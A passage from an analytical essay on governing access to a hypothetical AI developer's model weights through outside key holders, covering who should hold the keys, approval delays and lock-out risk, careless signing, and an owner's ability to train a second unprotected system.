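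A hostile chip maker is worse, because it can build a weakness into the device that holds the readable weights. For links between sites, the Level 5 draft requires two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that one bad device doesn't expose the data. Larch can use this method for its own links but not for the chip that runs the model, because whichever chip does the calculation needs the readable weights. Dividing powers among Larch's staff and outside keepers doesn't solve this problem.

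### Who should hold the outside keys?

The outside keepers have to be independent enough to refuse, competent enough to understand what they are signing, and available when Larch needs them. The judgements in the table are rough, and individual organisations will differ.

| Candidate | Independence from management | Technical competence | Availability | Likely way to capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
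| Board committee | Moderate | Usually low | Good | A dominant founder or shareholder picks its members |
| Auditor | Moderate | High | Good, under contract | It fears losing a large client |
| Cloud provider | High, unless it is a major investor | High | Excellent | It has commercial interests in the developer |
| Government body | High | Varies | Often slow | Political leaders replace its staff |
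| Rival developer | Very high | High | Doubtful | It obstructs a competitor, or the two companies make a deal |

There is little direct evidence about outside key holders at AI developers. The nearest comparison is with outsiders who test models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a project that Google supported, draws on discussions with 39 experts. Two of the dangers it identifies are stolen evaluator credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. It recommends time limits, among other measures.

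Both dangers would be smaller at Larch, because an outside keeper can't read the weights, and a stolen key provides only one of the four signatures needed to change a rule. Larch could also make each key expire after a year unless the other keepers renew it, so that an outsider who leaves her organisation and forgets to return the key doesn't remain a keeper indefinitely.

A cloud provider has skilled staff on duty all night, but it already has power over the machines. Giving it a keeper's seat would combine two powers that the design is supposed to separate. A rival is the least likely of the five to do the chief executive a favour, but it would learn when Larch was preparing a new system and might delay changes for its own benefit. Competition lawyers would probably object too.

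Some government bodies have relevant expertise. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But a public institute's priorities can change while it holds a key. The same researchers report that the US government refocused the US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on national security in 2025. A head of state might also want the models for himself, as Forethought warned.

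Larch's best choice is probably one independent director, one audit firm that doesn't keep its logs, and one public institute. The director may give in to a shareholder, the auditor may worry about its fees, and the institute may come under a new minister, but these pressures are unlikely to affect two of them at once. Three audit firms would be easier to organise, but all three might hope for more work from Larch.

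### Delay, lock-out and careless signatures

Security staff may object that seven days is far too long during an attack. The Level 5 draft reproduces NIST guidance that organisations should consider this risk when public safety depends on an immediate response. The design meets the objection for stopping an attack, since one engineer can do that at once. Two approvers on night duty can grant ordinary access within minutes.

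It doesn't resolve the objection for urgent repairs. If someone discovers a serious flaw in the enforcing code, the corrected version can't take effect for at least a week. Larch could let all three outsiders and three of the four employees shorten the wait to a day. But if each keeper is independently unavailable 10% of the time, that group would be unable to assemble about 31% of the time, and Larch would then have to keep the affected machines switched off. RAND's level 5 explicitly allows for such shutdowns, because it puts security ahead of keeping the system running. A company with paying customers may find a week-long shutdown hard to accept.

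The design handles lock-out better. If each keeper is unavailable 10% of the time, the ordinary quorum of two employees and two outsiders is unavailable about 3% of the time. This matters little because every change waits a week anyway. Daily work doesn't need the keepers, except when copies leave the protected machines, which requires any one of the three outsiders.

A harder problem is that keepers may sign changes without reading them. If both outside signers approve whatever arrives, the two employees in the group of four can in effect change the rules by themselves. Keepers are better placed to read carefully than ordinary approvers, because they might see two changes a month instead of dozens of requests a day. But a director can't judge whether a new version of the code that enforces the rules is safe, and will have to rely on the outside firm that reviewed it.

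Larch could require each proposal to include a plain statement of who gains and who loses power, written by someone other than the proposer. NIST suggests rotating two-person duties to make collusion harder, and rotation would also bring in people who aren't yet bored with the work. The audit firm could plant four improper changes a year, as in Rahman's scheme. A keeper who reads only half of what he signs, but rejects every improper change he reads, would have a one-in-sixteen chance of going undetected each year. These measures reduce the problem, but the quorum's structure can't ensure that members think about what they sign.

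### Could the owner build a second system?

The most serious objection is that Larch owns the company that the design is supposed to control. Its chief executive could leave the protected system as it is, set up another cluster with ordinary administrators, and train the next model there, so the keepers would be guarding only the older weights.

He couldn't move the existing weights to the new cluster without an outside keeper's approval, but he might not need them. A later RAND report points out that the insights behind a model are harder to keep in one place than its weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge. Larch's researchers could use what they know to train a comparable model.

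This would be expensive and hard to hide. In 2024, RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a leading model today probably costs more. Someone has to order the chips, pay for the electricity and assign the researchers. Larch could give the audit firm an inventory of its computers and require the board to notify the outside keepers before any large purchase. It could also get its cloud providers to agree to tell the keepers when Larch rents more than a set amount of computing power.

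With these additions, the design would probably reveal a second system that an executive tried to build in secret, but it wouldn't stop a second system that the board and main shareholders supported. They could cancel the contracts, announce a new security policy and have their own chief security officer accredit the new site, as the Level 5 draft allows.

Attestation could make this somewhat harder if the chips refused to run any software that the keepers hadn't signed. But Larch could buy other chips, and a chip maker that enforced such a rule for everyone would itself become a very powerful administrator. Only someone with authority over the owner can forbid an unprotected second system. A government could require outside keepers by law for training or running the most capable models, and inspect large data centres to check. Without such a law, the keepers' last resort is to resign and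 say publicly that the company's newest model is outside their control.
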